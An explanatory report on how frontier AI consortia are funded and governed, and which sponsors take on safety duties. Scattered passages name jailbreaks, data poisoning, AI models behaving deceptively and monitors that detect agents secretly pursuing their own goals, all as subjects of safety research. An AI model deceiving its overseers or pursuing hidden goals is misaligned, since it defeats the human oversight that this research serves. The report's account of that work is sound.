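# Frontier AI Consortia and the Sponsors They Do Not Bind

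## What it means to pay for a consortium without being bound by it

A frontier AI consortium is a standing arrangement in which several independent companies or states pool money, staff, computing power or rules to build the most capable general-purpose AI models or to make those models safer. Some of the parties that pay for a consortium take on duties when they do so, while others take on none.

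The AI Safety Fund, which provides more than $10 million for independent research, has some backers that are bound by the Frontier Model Forum's membership rules and others that are not. The Forum, an industry non-profit, now manages the fund. According to its *AI Safety Fund*, supporters since October 2023 include four AI developers that belong to the Forum (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI), as well as the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn. The Forum's *Membership* requires members to publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing the risks of their models, show that they have safety reviews which may delay or suspend a release, and help pay for the Forum's safety work for at least three years. The Packard Foundation contributes to the same fund but has none of these obligations. It is also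 ineligible to join the Forum, because applicants must prove that they can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale.

In this case, Anthropic is a bound member, a party that has accepted the consortium's duties and can be held to them by treaty, contract, statutes or expulsion. The Packard Foundation is an unbound sponsor, a party that gives money, goods, services or public backing without accepting those duties. For a consortium that trains or tests large models, in-kind contributions such as computing time and engineers' work may be worth more than a grant.

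The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* defines "frontier AI" as the general-purpose models that make up the state of the art at a given time. The Forum uses a lower standard for admitting members, under which a model qualifies if it outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least twelve months. A company that trains no new models will therefore eventually fail to meet the standard.

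The unbound sponsor has no settled name. Treaty lawyers call any state that is not a party to a treaty a "third State", but most third states have never contributed money. International organisations admit "observers", who attend meetings, usually without a vote, and may or may not contribute. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development has "adherents". *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) counts 47 adherents to the organisation's AI recommendation, nine of which are not members. Those nine are nearly the opposite of unbound sponsors, since they endorsed the rules without joining the organisation.

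### Duties, money and votes

A consortium allocates safety obligations, funding and decision rights. Safety obligations are duties to do or refrain from something to reduce the risk from an AI model, such as testing it before release. Funding is money or in-kind contributions. Decision rights are the powers to vote, veto, appoint leaders, set the agenda or allocate resources. In the Frontier Model Forum, all three fall to the same companies, which accept the membership criteria, fund the organisation through their fees and have representatives on its operating board.

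A party can pay a good deal towards a consortium and have no say in its decisions. At CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, member states pay towards capital and operating costs and vote in the Council. Observers have no vote, yet CERN has usually given that status to states that had made significant contributions to its infrastructure. Japan and the United States are observers for the Large Hadron Collider. Funding agencies from non-member countries also help to finance and build the experiments they take part in, according to CERN's *Member States*. The members also decide who becomes an observer. When Japan sought observer status for the collider's upgrade, approval required a two-thirds majority of all member states, according to the resolution from CERN (2024). CERN's duties have nothing to do with AI safety, but an AI consortium could separate funding from voting in the same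 way.

Companies can also take on duties without paying or voting. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies accepted a list of safety commitments at the White House's request, though there was no pooled fund or council. The White House had a decision right, because it wrote the agenda, but no duties under it.

### Where an obligation comes from

Duties differ in who can enforce them. Their usual sources, from strongest to weakest, are a treaty, a contract, the statutes or bylaws of an association, the condition of a grant, and a pledge. This order is rough, because breaking a contract with a fixed penalty can hurt more than breaking a treaty whose other parties cannot agree on a response.

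The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) requires the parties to a treaty in force to perform it in good faith and bars them from using their domestic law as an excuse for not doing so. Except where a rule has become international custom, a state outside the treaty acquires a duty only if the parties meant to impose one and that state expressly accepts it in writing. Sending money does not count as acceptance. A state that has signed but not yet ratified has a limited duty to avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, until it makes clear that it will not join.

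The other states enforce the treaty. After a material breach, they can suspend or end it if they all agree, and a state specially affected by the breach can suspend it only between itself and the offender. If the two sides dispute such a step and do not settle the dispute within twelve months, either can ask the UN Secretary-General to start conciliation. The convention covers only treaties between states, so a government that has promised to control frontier models still has to bind the companies through its own law.

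Companies can bind each other by contract, and a party injured by a breach can sue for damages or a court order. The most fully developed example for frontier AI is a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, which *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) examines under competition law. In one version, the developers agree with each other to have a third party test their models for dangerous capabilities, to notify one another if a model fails, and to pause certain research until the model meets safety thresholds. In another, each developer signs separately with the same auditor and promises to pause whenever the auditor reports that its own model or a rival's has failed. Under the second version, presumably the auditor, and not the rivals, could sue a developer that broke its promise.

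Within an association, the board or assembly enforces the statutes and bylaws, usually by suspension or expulsion. Even a party without a member's vote can lose its seat. In March 2022, CERN's Council suspended the observer status of the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, an international institute based in Russia. A self-regulatory organisation, a body that an industry runs or funds to set rules for its members, relies on the same sanction. The effect of expulsion depends on whether a government regulator oversees the body. American brokers must belong to theirs to do business with the public. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that the three companies are exploring a body on that model. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, they plan to start it without government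 oversight. An AI developer expelled from such a body could therefore go on selling its models.

Unlike the duties described so far, a grant condition binds the recipient, and the funder enforces it by withholding the next instalment or asking for its money back. A sponsor can therefore require safety work of others while owing none itself. The grant agreement may well be a legal contract, but it ranks lower here because a recipient who dislikes the terms can usually do without the next payment.

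The last form of commitment is the pledge, a public promise that creates no legal duty by its own terms. Journalists, customers and employees can press a company to keep it. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the 2023 commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched each company's publications for evidence that it had met them. The average score was 53% overall and 17% for protecting model weights, the trained parameters that a thief could copy and run. The scores cover only what companies had disclosed by the end of 2024. Some may have done more than they published, but outsiders couldn't tell because the commitments came with no penalties and no monitoring.

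The White House and six companies signed a successor, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, on September 29, 2026. President Trump called it "morally binding", but it creates no new regulatory requirements, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* noted. A regulator might still act against a broken pledge indirectly, because American law forbids deceptive practices in commerce, and a company that advertises a safety measure it never took runs some risk of violating that law.

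### Four kinds of unbound sponsor

The philanthropic funder is the simplest kind of sponsor. It has no AI model of its own and sells nothing to the developers. Its influence lies mostly in whether it will give again.

A supplier or investor has more at stake. According to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*, Microsoft owns roughly 27% of OpenAI and has rights to its intellectual property through 2032 and a share of its revenue through 2030. Such a stake can bring influence and an interest in early release without any duty to test. Yet Microsoft is a bound member of the Frontier Model Forum, so the same company can be an unbound sponsor in one arrangement and a bound member in another.

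Suppliers sometimes sign safety texts too. Nvidia, whose main business is chips, signed both the 2023 commitments and the 2026 ones, though the 2026 duties are aimed at companies that train and deploy frontier models. Wang and colleagues found the same mismatch in the 2023 commitments, some of which, such as guarding model weights, seemed inappropriate for companies that largely do not develop models.

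A government that convenes a consortium lends it authority. Trump signed the Joint Commitment alongside the company leaders, but all four of its layers of controls and audits apply to the companies. Unlike other sponsors, a government can later turn the promise into law, and the text quoted in The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* leaves that open: "it may make sense to codify these steps".

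A competitor that supports rules it does not adopt is the hardest kind to define. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow the development of frontier capabilities until safety research catches up. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* recounts that two rival chief executives, OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk, joined the call the same day. Anthropic committed to one step, giving outside evaluators standing access to its internal systems. Joining the call did not commit the other two to anything, though a competitor can leave this category at any time by adopting the rules.

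OpenAI promises in its charter to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to human-level AI first. Keeping this promise would make OpenAI an in-kind contributor to a rival. Felstead points out that the charter does not define such a project or what "close" means.

### Why a party stays outside

Many sponsors have no models to regulate, so the question of whether the consortium binds them hardly arises. For example, a requirement to test models before release would not affect a foundation that releases none.

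Liability is a more serious reason for a developer not to be bound. The law firm Holland & Knight warns companies that join a pacing agreement about directors' duties to shareholders, state laws on frontier AI, private lawsuits and disputes over who pays for harm. Accepting a duty also gives a future plaintiff a definite standard to judge the company by, which a speech in favour of safety does not.

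States have to deal with domestic politics. A legislature may refuse to ratify a treaty that the president has signed, and a later president may undo commitments that needed no ratification. In January 2025 an executive order revoked the previous administration's federal AI safety requirements, which *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) lists among the reasons outside pressure on developers has weakened. The present administration prefers that companies police themselves, so it can host a signing ceremony, but a binding law would be an awkward next step. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the resulting commitments as a self-regulatory framework.

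Competition gives developers their own reason to avoid being bound. Safety work costs money, and a rival that skips it can charge less or release sooner. Developers might all be better off if they all accepted the duty, but each has reason to hold off while its rivals are not bound.

Antitrust law makes this harder to solve, at least in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, but they ordinarily condemn agreements to restrict output without doing so, and a joint pause in development looks a lot like such an agreement. Felstead sees little legal risk if a developer pauses truly on its own, considerable risk in a contract to pause, and an arguable defence if an independent auditor applies objective tests. A pause that the law requires is not a violation.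 The contract therefore carries the most antitrust risk, though it is the only instrument by which companies could bind each other without waiting for a government.

Private plaintiffs can bring antitrust cases as well as the authorities, and one such suit has already been filed. Nine days after Amodei's essay, Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported a suit alleging that the four companies had coordinated a slowdown at the expense of paying subscribers. The Biden administration withdrew the official guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, and aicentral found no replacement in mid-2026. In April, Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, spoke of "creative solutions" but also of cracking down on unlawful collaboration, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief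 wants US to be AI giant* (2026). AI companies have since asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning building barriers against rivals, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

Antitrust is still a poor excuse for a developer that refuses to let outside evaluators into its own company, because letting them in requires no coordination with competitors, as Holland & Knight observe.

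### Five questions for every case

1. Who pays, and in what form? A body that could replace a donor within a month is in a different position from one that runs on a single supplier's computers.
2. Who decides? The answer can change without any donor moving. The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, first administered the AI Safety Fund. It announced its closure in June 2025, and the Forum took over, so philanthropic money now sits with an organisation whose board the developers fill.
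3. Who owes what, and to whom? Wang and colleagues had to write their own indicators because the wording of the 2023 commitments gave no test of when a company had done enough.
4. Who checks? The Joint Commitment calls for an independent external auditor, but it is each company that partners with one.
5. Who can leave? A state can withdraw from a treaty on the terms it contains or with the consent of all the parties. If the treaty is silent, the state generally cannot withdraw at all, unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and then it must give twelve months' notice. A Forum member commits itself to three years of funding. A sponsor that has signed nothing can stop tomorrow.

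## The Frontier Model Forum and pooled funds for safety research

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. The same six companies were its members in June 2026, according to the *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), which the Forum's executive director gave to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives. The members did not include SpaceX, which owns xAI, or any Chinese developer.

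The Forum is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the American tax category for business leagues and chambers of commerce. Such bodies may lobby, but the Forum has a policy against it, and Meserole told the subcommittee that he would not advocate specific policy measures. The Forum therefore campaigns neither for nor against binding rules for its member companies, though they can still lobby for themselves.

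Each member of the Frontier Model Forum has one representative on its operating board. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, a director of AI and machine learning at Amazon's cloud business, and four people who work on policy or external affairs. None of these titles suggests control over when a model is released, so the board is probably better placed to agree on guidance than to hold one back.

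The Forum relies on its members' fees. Its operating revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. The annual report does not include a fee schedule, but if all six companies paid the same, each would have paid $500,000 in 2025. Three years of such payments is a small commitment for companies that spend billions on AI, but losing any one company's fees would noticeably reduce the Forum's revenue.

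### What a member has to do

The Forum publishes one set of membership criteria for everyone, while some AI consortia sell membership in tiers. A member must publish safety guidelines, pay its share, and publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society. It must also take part in the Forum's workshops and support outside research, including third-party evaluations and independent studies of AI's effects on society.

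A company can meet most of these criteria with documents. It has to show that its safety reviews may delay or suspend a release, but the Forum doesn't specify any test result that would require it to do so. A developer can therefore qualify even if its reviews have never delayed a release.

The Forum publishes more specific guidance. In May 2025, for example, it described an emerging consensus among developers on how capable a model must be in biology before it may need further assessment or stronger safeguards. The membership criteria do not require anyone to follow this guidance.

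They also do not name a penalty for a member that falls short, or provide for regular re-examination or expulsion, though the bylaws may. All four founders and both later members still belonged in June 2026, so no company appears to have lost its membership. This could be because every member has complied or because nobody has checked. Either way, the Forum has no public record of enforcing its members' duties. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are planning a separate body to set standards.

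If the Forum expelled a company, the most useful thing the company would lose is probably access to other members' warnings about attacks on their models.

### How the information-sharing agreement works

The members' experts and lawyers spent about a year working out what the companies could safely tell each other. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, all the members then signed an agreement, which the Forum announced on March 28, 2025. Meserole calls it a "side agreement", separate from the conditions of membership.

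The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* sets out three categories, and information must fit one of them before a company can share it. "Vulnerabilities" are flaws in a model or its safeguards, such as jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to do what its developer has blocked). "Threats" are attempts to gain access to a model or manipulate it, including who is behind them and how they work. "Capabilities of concern" are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

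The company then shares the material with other members through a confidential channel. The Forum designed the legal and technical arrangements to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law.

Recipients can use the material only for certain purposes. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine, including detecting threats, testing models, strengthening safeguards and preparing for incidents. A recipient may, for instance, generate training data to close a known safety gap. All nine concern safety or security, so a company should not use a rival's disclosure to make its own products more capable.

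These limits bind the company that receives information, but the company that holds it seems to have no matching duty to share it. The Forum consistently describes sharing as voluntary, and its public accounts mention no obligation to warn the others about a newly discovered jailbreak. However, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, a contribution to an online discussion, notes that the full agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether or how the companies enforce it. The contributor also saw promise in companies using such a channel to share safety research with each other that they would be unwilling to publish.

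By February 2026, members had used the agreement to exchange security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The Forum had also used these exchanges to develop guidance and test data for biology and cybersecurity prompts that could serve either legitimate or harmful work. It reports "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies, but gives no figures or worked examples that would let an outsider judge their size.

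Governments are not part of the agreement, though the Forum is exploring how to share information with them. It distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting, in which a company notifies an authority after a defined event, usually because the law requires it. The Forum also warns against rules that would make sharing trigger a duty to report, because companies would then share less. That worry is reasonable, but without such rules, six competitors could know about a dangerous capability before any government does.

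Meserole told Congress that policymakers had been relatively unaware of how fast models' cyber capabilities were advancing. He recommended strengthening existing channels, including the voluntary ones many developers have with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He also asked for clearer guidance on what companies can share under antitrust and export control law, so signing the agreement evidently did not end the legal uncertainty.

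The Forum now plans to try sharing warnings with non-member companies, starting with other frontier developers. The safety case for this is good, since a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others. But a developer could then receive the warnings without meeting the membership criteria or paying the fees, and would have one less reason to join.

### Who chose the AI Safety Fund's grants

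The Forum also pools money for outside researchers through the AI Safety Fund. It usually describes the fund as more than $10 million, and its annual report gives the figure as $12 million. The report lists the donors but not how much each gave. Amazon and Meta are Forum members but are not on the list, so membership does not oblige a company to give to the fund.

The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* announced the fund's first round in April 2024. The Meridian Institute, which ran the fund at first, invited researchers to apply. Twelve recipients shared $4 million for work on biological risks, dangerous capabilities and deceptive behaviour by AI models. Projects had to study model versions that developers had already deployed. The research could therefore improve the tests for later models, but any danger a grantee found would be in a product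 already in use.

The second round was open to competition. In the AI Safety Fund's *Cybersecurity AI Research* (2024), Meridian offered $350,000 to $600,000 for projects of up to a year. Meridian stated that the fund was independent of its funders and that criticism of them would not disqualify a proposal. Applicants had to follow a conflict-of-interest policy.

Proposals were due in January 2025, but the Forum took over from Meridian before the fund made its second round of awards. In November, the Forum awarded more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients, listed in its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. They were chosen from over 100 proposals "through a rigorous review process", but the announcement does not identify the reviewers, so it is unclear how much of the selection Meridian had already made.

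Nothing in the list of winners suggests that the developers steered money away from awkward subjects. Apollo Research, for example, received a grant to build monitors that detect AI agents secretly pursuing their own goals. But who could steer the money has changed. The Frontier Model Forum's website once described the fund as independently administered and no longer does. A researcher whose results embarrass one of the six companies may later have to apply to those companies' association for more money.

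The two rounds total about $9.2 million, which leaves between $1 million and $3 million for further grants, before running costs. The Forum plans to spend the remainder on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks in safety research, and it will presumably decide which bottlenecks are urgent.

A donor outside the Forum, such as the Packard Foundation, gets public credit and shares in any benefits of the research. One result is the Virology Capabilities Test, 322 questions by the non-profit SecureBio that measure whether a model can help someone solve practical problems in experiments with viruses. Safety teams, regulators and academic researchers can use it whether or not they gave to the fund. The foundation has no seat on the Forum's board and cannot take part in the information sharing. It does not have to do safety work, and none of the fund's public documents requires it to give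 again.

The companies that gave to the fund took on no extra obligations by doing so. OpenAI has duties as a member of the Forum, but its donation does not require it to run the virology test on its next model or to act on the score.

### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, runs a larger fund, the Alignment Project, with a similar mix of donors. It pays for research into making AI systems do what people intend and keeping them under human control. The fund opened in July 2025 with £15 million. By February 2026 the total had reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

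The original backers included Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business, Schmidt Sciences, two British public research funders and Canada's AI Safety Institute. OpenAI, Microsoft, Australia's AI Safety Institute and several philanthropic and investment funds joined in February 2026. Amazon's contribution is at least partly in kind. Boston University's *Andrea Lincoln appointed to Expert Advisory Board* (2025) puts it at up to £5 million in cloud computing credits. The credits probably cost Amazon less than that to provide.

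Four of the Forum's six members support the project. Google is not listed as a supporter, though one of the project's expert advisers works at Google DeepMind. The table compares the lists of supporters.

| Party | Member of the Forum | Listed donor to the AI Safety Fund | Listed backer of the Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Yes | No | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | No |
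| Meta | Yes | No | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Schmidt Sciences | No | Yes | Yes |
| Packard Foundation, McGovern Foundation, Jaan Tallinn | No | Yes | No |

The UK AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), published by the institute, explains how it chose them. The institute's "research sponsors" judged the initial proposals on relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use and the team's ability to deliver, then helped the shortlisted applicants improve their plans. A separate panel assessed the full applications so that nobody judged a full application they had helped improve, and a selection board made the decisions.

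Under the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, each funder could review and score applications by its own criteria before the final decisions. The guidance does not name the funders that would do so, but Anthropic and Amazon at least had the opportunity, since they were backers before any applications arrived.

OpenAI contributed later. Its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* states that the company's grant did not influence selection and only allowed the institute to fund more projects it had already vetted. The timing makes this claim credible for the first round.

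Developers that back the project make no commitments about their own models. OpenAI promised $7.5 million (£5.6 million), and its announcement contains no promise to test, delay or limit a model in return. The researchers, by contrast, must pass financial checks, report on milestones and not spend the money on lobbying. They normally receive it in monthly payments after doing the work. If a project fails, the funders can end the grant and ask for part of it back. The researchers own what they invent, but the project gets a free licence to use it and can pass that licence on to others, which in principle could include the developers.

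The government's own plans also changed. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced that a second round would open that summer. By August it was telling researchers on the website of *The Alignment Project* that it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year, though it expected to offer other academic grants.

### Paying for research instead of accepting limits

Critics of such funds worry that a developer can cheaply buy a reputation for caution by paying for other people's research and appearing beside governments and charities on a list of supporters, while still deciding for itself when a model is safe enough to release. Quinn, in *OpenAI and Microsoft Join UK Effort to Rein In Rogue AI*, also questions whether spending on safety can keep pace with the industry's growth.

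OpenAI replies that the grant comes on top of its own alignment work. It argues that developers are best placed to do research that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power, while independent teams can test different assumptions and pursue ideas that don't fit any company's plans. Today's dominant methods may also fail as models improve, and the field will then need research that doesn't depend on them. In the UK government's press release *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, OpenAI's vice-president of research, Mia Glaese, adds that no organisation will solve the hardest problems alone.

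These are good reasons to pay for outside research, but they do not explain why a company that pays should not also accept limits. The Forum comes closer to answering this with its work on frontier AI frameworks, the documents in which developers set out how they will manage the most severe risks. It can fairly claim that its members both support research and have such frameworks, but each company writes its own framework and can change it.

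In their statements, none of the funders cites a grant as a reason to be excused from a duty, so there is no direct evidence that the money has replaced one. Timing is a more serious problem, because the institute recommended that most Alignment Project research last between six months and two years, and developers will release several models in that time. The research may come too late for those models, but a limit on releases would apply to them.

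A fund could ask every developer that donates to run the tests the fund pays for before each major release and to publish the results. Some donors might stop giving. The Alignment Project could probably survive that, since OpenAI provided about a fifth of its money and the British government could choose to replace it. It would be harder for the AI Safety Fund to impose this condition, because the companies it would bind sit on the board of the organisation that manages the fund.

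## Open consortia with nominal or paid membership

Unlike the Frontier Model Forum, some consortia accept almost any organisation willing to contribute. More than 280 organisations have joined one run by the US government's standards agency, which asks them for expertise, data and equipment. Industry foundations instead charge annual dues, usually in tiers, and members in the more expensive tiers tend to have more say in what the foundation does.

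### The NIST consortium

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began recruiting in November 2023 for its AI Safety Institute Consortium, which was to develop reliable ways of measuring whether AI systems are trustworthy. NIST had received more than 600 letters of interest by mid-January 2024, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023). It then closed applications for more than two years.

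NIST's first list of members included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It also included two organisations that test frontier models (METR and Apollo Research), several banks, dozens of universities and the New York Public Library. The Frontier Model Forum joined in its own right.

The founding notice from NIST (2023) required each successful applicant to sign a cooperative research and development agreement, a contract under which a federal laboratory and an outside party do research together. American law lets both parties contribute staff, facilities and equipment, but only the outside party may contribute money. NIST can offer a separate agreement to organisations that cannot legally sign such a contract.

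The first list labels five organizations "Provisional Member": the AFL-CIO Technology Institute, the Coalition for Health AI, Lucid Privacy Group, Stability AI and Thomson Reuters. It does not define the term. The label most likely means that NIST had selected them but they had not yet signed, because a NIST collection of members' statements distinguishes "current and provisional members". If so, these five were listed as members before they had any duties under the consortium.

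Members mainly contribute in kind. In its current invitation, NIST asks for technical expertise; models, data or products; infrastructure to support projects; and space for workshops. The invitation mentions no fee and sets no minimum contribution. One small member, Civic Hacker, offered staff time, software, prototypes and memos. A frontier developer could offer far more, such as access to its models, but the invitation does not oblige it to.

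The published duties mostly concern staffing and publicity. A member must name in its agreement every person who works on consortium research, even informally. According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, members may describe their role in public only in a standard paragraph, which states that NIST does not evaluate commercial products under the consortium or endorse any. A member must also send NIST the draft of any opinion piece it wants to publish. These rules sensibly stop a company from advertising its membership as a safety certificate, but they also make it awkward for a member to criticise the consortium's direction.

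None of NIST's public documents requires a developer to test its own models or to act on what the consortium learns. OpenAI can therefore be a member under a signed contract without taking on any safety obligation for what it releases.

In 2025 NIST renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and in May 2026 it renamed the consortium too. MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* pointed out that both had lost the word "safety". According to NIST's announcement, the NIST AI Consortium, as it is now called, will concentrate on measurement, innovation and adoption, and will promote the use of American AI. Existing members did not have to reapply, but they had to sign an amendment accepting the changes. By October, NIST's invitation described the goal as a measurement science for "super intelligence" instead of the original "trustworthy and responsible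 AI".

NIST's May announcement credits the consortium's work under its old name with laying a foundation for AI measurement but names no finished standard or test, so it is hard to say what that work achieved. In July NIST expected activities to "resume in earnest" in August, so they had evidently slowed or stopped. Six task groups now have more concrete assignments. One will write "zero drafts", early versions of testing standards that NIST will pass to private standards bodies, and another will produce templates for documenting models and data. The chemical and biological security group, whose work is closest to frontier risk, is restarting after a break.

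### What sponsors buy at the Coalition for Secure AI

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) writes guidance and software for protecting AI systems from attack. OASIS Open, a non-profit that develops technical standards, hosts CoSAI and supplies its administrative staff. CoSAI started in July 2024 and had more than 45 partner organisations a year later, with EY, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia among its top-tier sponsors, according to CoSAI's *Coalition for Secure AI Marks First Anniversary* (2025).

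CoSAI's charter (2024) covers risks such as stolen models, poisoned training data and malicious prompts. It leaves out misinformation, bias, and the use of AI to generate malware or phishing messages. A developer could therefore follow all of CoSAI's guidance and still sell a model that writes malware on request.

CoSAI's *Join Us* lists the annual dues, and the coalition's governance rules set out the seats that come with them.

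| Level | Annual dues | Governing board | Technical committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premier sponsor | $70,000 | One seat, one vote | One seat |
| General sponsor, by number of employees | $31,500 (2,000 or more); $19,000 (500–1,999); $12,500 (100–499); $6,300 (10–99); $2,600 (under 10) | One seat, one vote | No reserved seat, unless it is a founding sponsor |
| General sponsor that is a university, a non-profit trade association or one of certain government agencies | $1,300 | One seat, one vote | No reserved seat, unless it is a founding sponsor |
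| Contributor | Free | None | The board may appoint a few |

A university that pays $1,300 has the same vote on the board as Google. A large company pays $38,500 more for the Premier tier than for General sponsorship. In return, it gets a reserved technical seat and more publicity, and it can direct $20,000 of its dues to extra services if the board agrees, according to OASIS Open's comparison of tiers.

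A sponsor can decline its board seat. To take the seat, it must sign a contributor licence agreement, which governs how others may use the material its staff contribute. Under OASIS Open's *Membership Agreement* (2025), a company that doesn't sign still pays its dues and keeps the title of sponsor, an option OASIS Open (2020) had already confirmed in a clarification of its rules. Such a company is close to an unbound sponsor, though it must still follow OASIS's bylaws and antitrust policy. Signing would add only licensing duties, so the sponsors on the board are no more bound on safety than a company that doesn't sign.

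Any sponsor can leave at any time and for any reason, but gets no refund. The agreement caps the liability of the sponsor and OASIS to each other at one year's dues, so even the largest sponsor risks no more than $70,000 under it.

### How CoSAI would approve a guide

Suppose a university researcher and a Premier sponsor both want CoSAI to publish a guide to signing AI models cryptographically so that customers can detect tampering. The researcher's university is not a sponsor.

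The sponsor has influence before drafting begins. Its board representative helps decide which workstreams (project groups) CoSAI will have and what each will cover. Its representative on the technical committee then helps set the workstream's roadmap. CoSAI's governance rules (CoSAI, 2024), which the board updated in October 2025, let one company hold both positions, but not two seats on the same committee.

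The researcher can comment on a draft or report an error without signing anything. To submit text, she must sign a licence agreement, and so must her university if she represents it. She can attend meetings and propose changes to the workstream's scope. The technical committee could also choose her to lead the workstream, since leaders need not come from a sponsor.

Once contributors agree on the guide, the workstream's leaders ask the technical committee and the board to review it for five days. The technical committee must then approve it by a majority of all its voting members. The board decides next, normally by consensus over three to five days. OASIS Open's *Open Project Rules* (2022) do not allow the board to delegate this decision to the technical committee. The sponsor therefore has a say in two decisions on which the researcher cannot vote.

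A contributor who pays nothing could get a vote in CoSAI through a non-sponsor seat on its technical committee. CoSAI keeps at least two of these seats, and at most one for each active workstream. The board, which includes representatives of Google and Microsoft, fills them by consensus, so the contributor would need the sponsors' approval. The technical committee also has one vote on the board, which it must give to someone from a non-sponsor seat so that no company has two board votes.

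If the board rejected the guide, the researcher could still publish it elsewhere, because CoSAI releases its documents and code under open licences. Under OASIS's rules, nobody may delete contributed material. But she could not call her version an official CoSAI release. The sponsors also control whether CoSAI's work goes to bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), where it might gain more authority.

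If the board approved the guide, neither of them would have to follow it. The charter keeps CoSAI's work separate from participants' own products, so the sponsor could vote for the guide and still sell unsigned models. The only duties that affect its business apply to the material it contributes. It must let others use that material under the open licence, and it promises not to enforce its patents against them for doing so.

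### The Appia Foundation and other Linux Foundation projects

The Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that manages open-source projects, announced the Appia Foundation on June 17, 2026. Appia plans to turn broad international standards into specific criteria that an assessor can check. If a developer shows that its model meets the relevant criteria, a company that builds on the model can reuse the evidence instead of assessing the whole system again.

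These criteria could come to matter more than CoSAI's guidance, because customers could require them in contracts and insurers could use them to price the risk of an AI system. The Appia Foundation stresses that meeting its criteria does not make a company compliant with the law, but a regulator could still accept it as evidence of compliance.

Appia has three membership tiers, Steering, General and Contributor, but its home page lists no prices. General members help shape all of the work, and Contributor members take part in particular workstreams. The Steering Committee makes the larger decisions, including whether Appia will develop its own certification schemes. Appia says membership is open at the General and Contributor tiers, which suggests that a newcomer cannot buy a steering seat.

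Appia's home page does not include its charter either. Its host, the Linux Foundation's Joint Development Foundation, gives each project its own governance, so other projects are only a rough guide. One of them, the Alliance for OpenUSD, develops standards for 3D graphics. Under the procedures in AOUSD (2026), a technical committee reviews documents and makes a written recommendation, and the steering committee then approves the documents. If Appia copies this arrangement, its top tier will have final approval of the criteria, much as CoSAI's board does of its guidance.

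The Linux Foundation has no single policy on how much influence money may have over technical decisions. The charter of the OpenAPI Initiative, which maintains a standard for describing software interfaces, states that membership gives no right to influence technical direction directly. That influence comes from contributing to the specifications.

The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), which oversees open protocols and tools for AI agents, gives more power to members that pay more. Its top tier, Platinum, costs $350,000 a year for a company that already belongs to the Linux Foundation. Gold costs $200,000 and Silver between $5,000 and $75,000, according to AAIF's fee table. AAIF's list of benefits guarantees each of the eight Platinum members a board seat, while Gold members elect representatives to shared seats. The board also appointed a technical committee with one representative from each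 Platinum member, and Platinum members chair all seven new working groups, according to an AAIF update. AAIF (2026) counted 146 members in February 2026, so 138 of them had no representative on the committee, which reviews new projects. The Platinum tier is now full, so other companies cannot join it.

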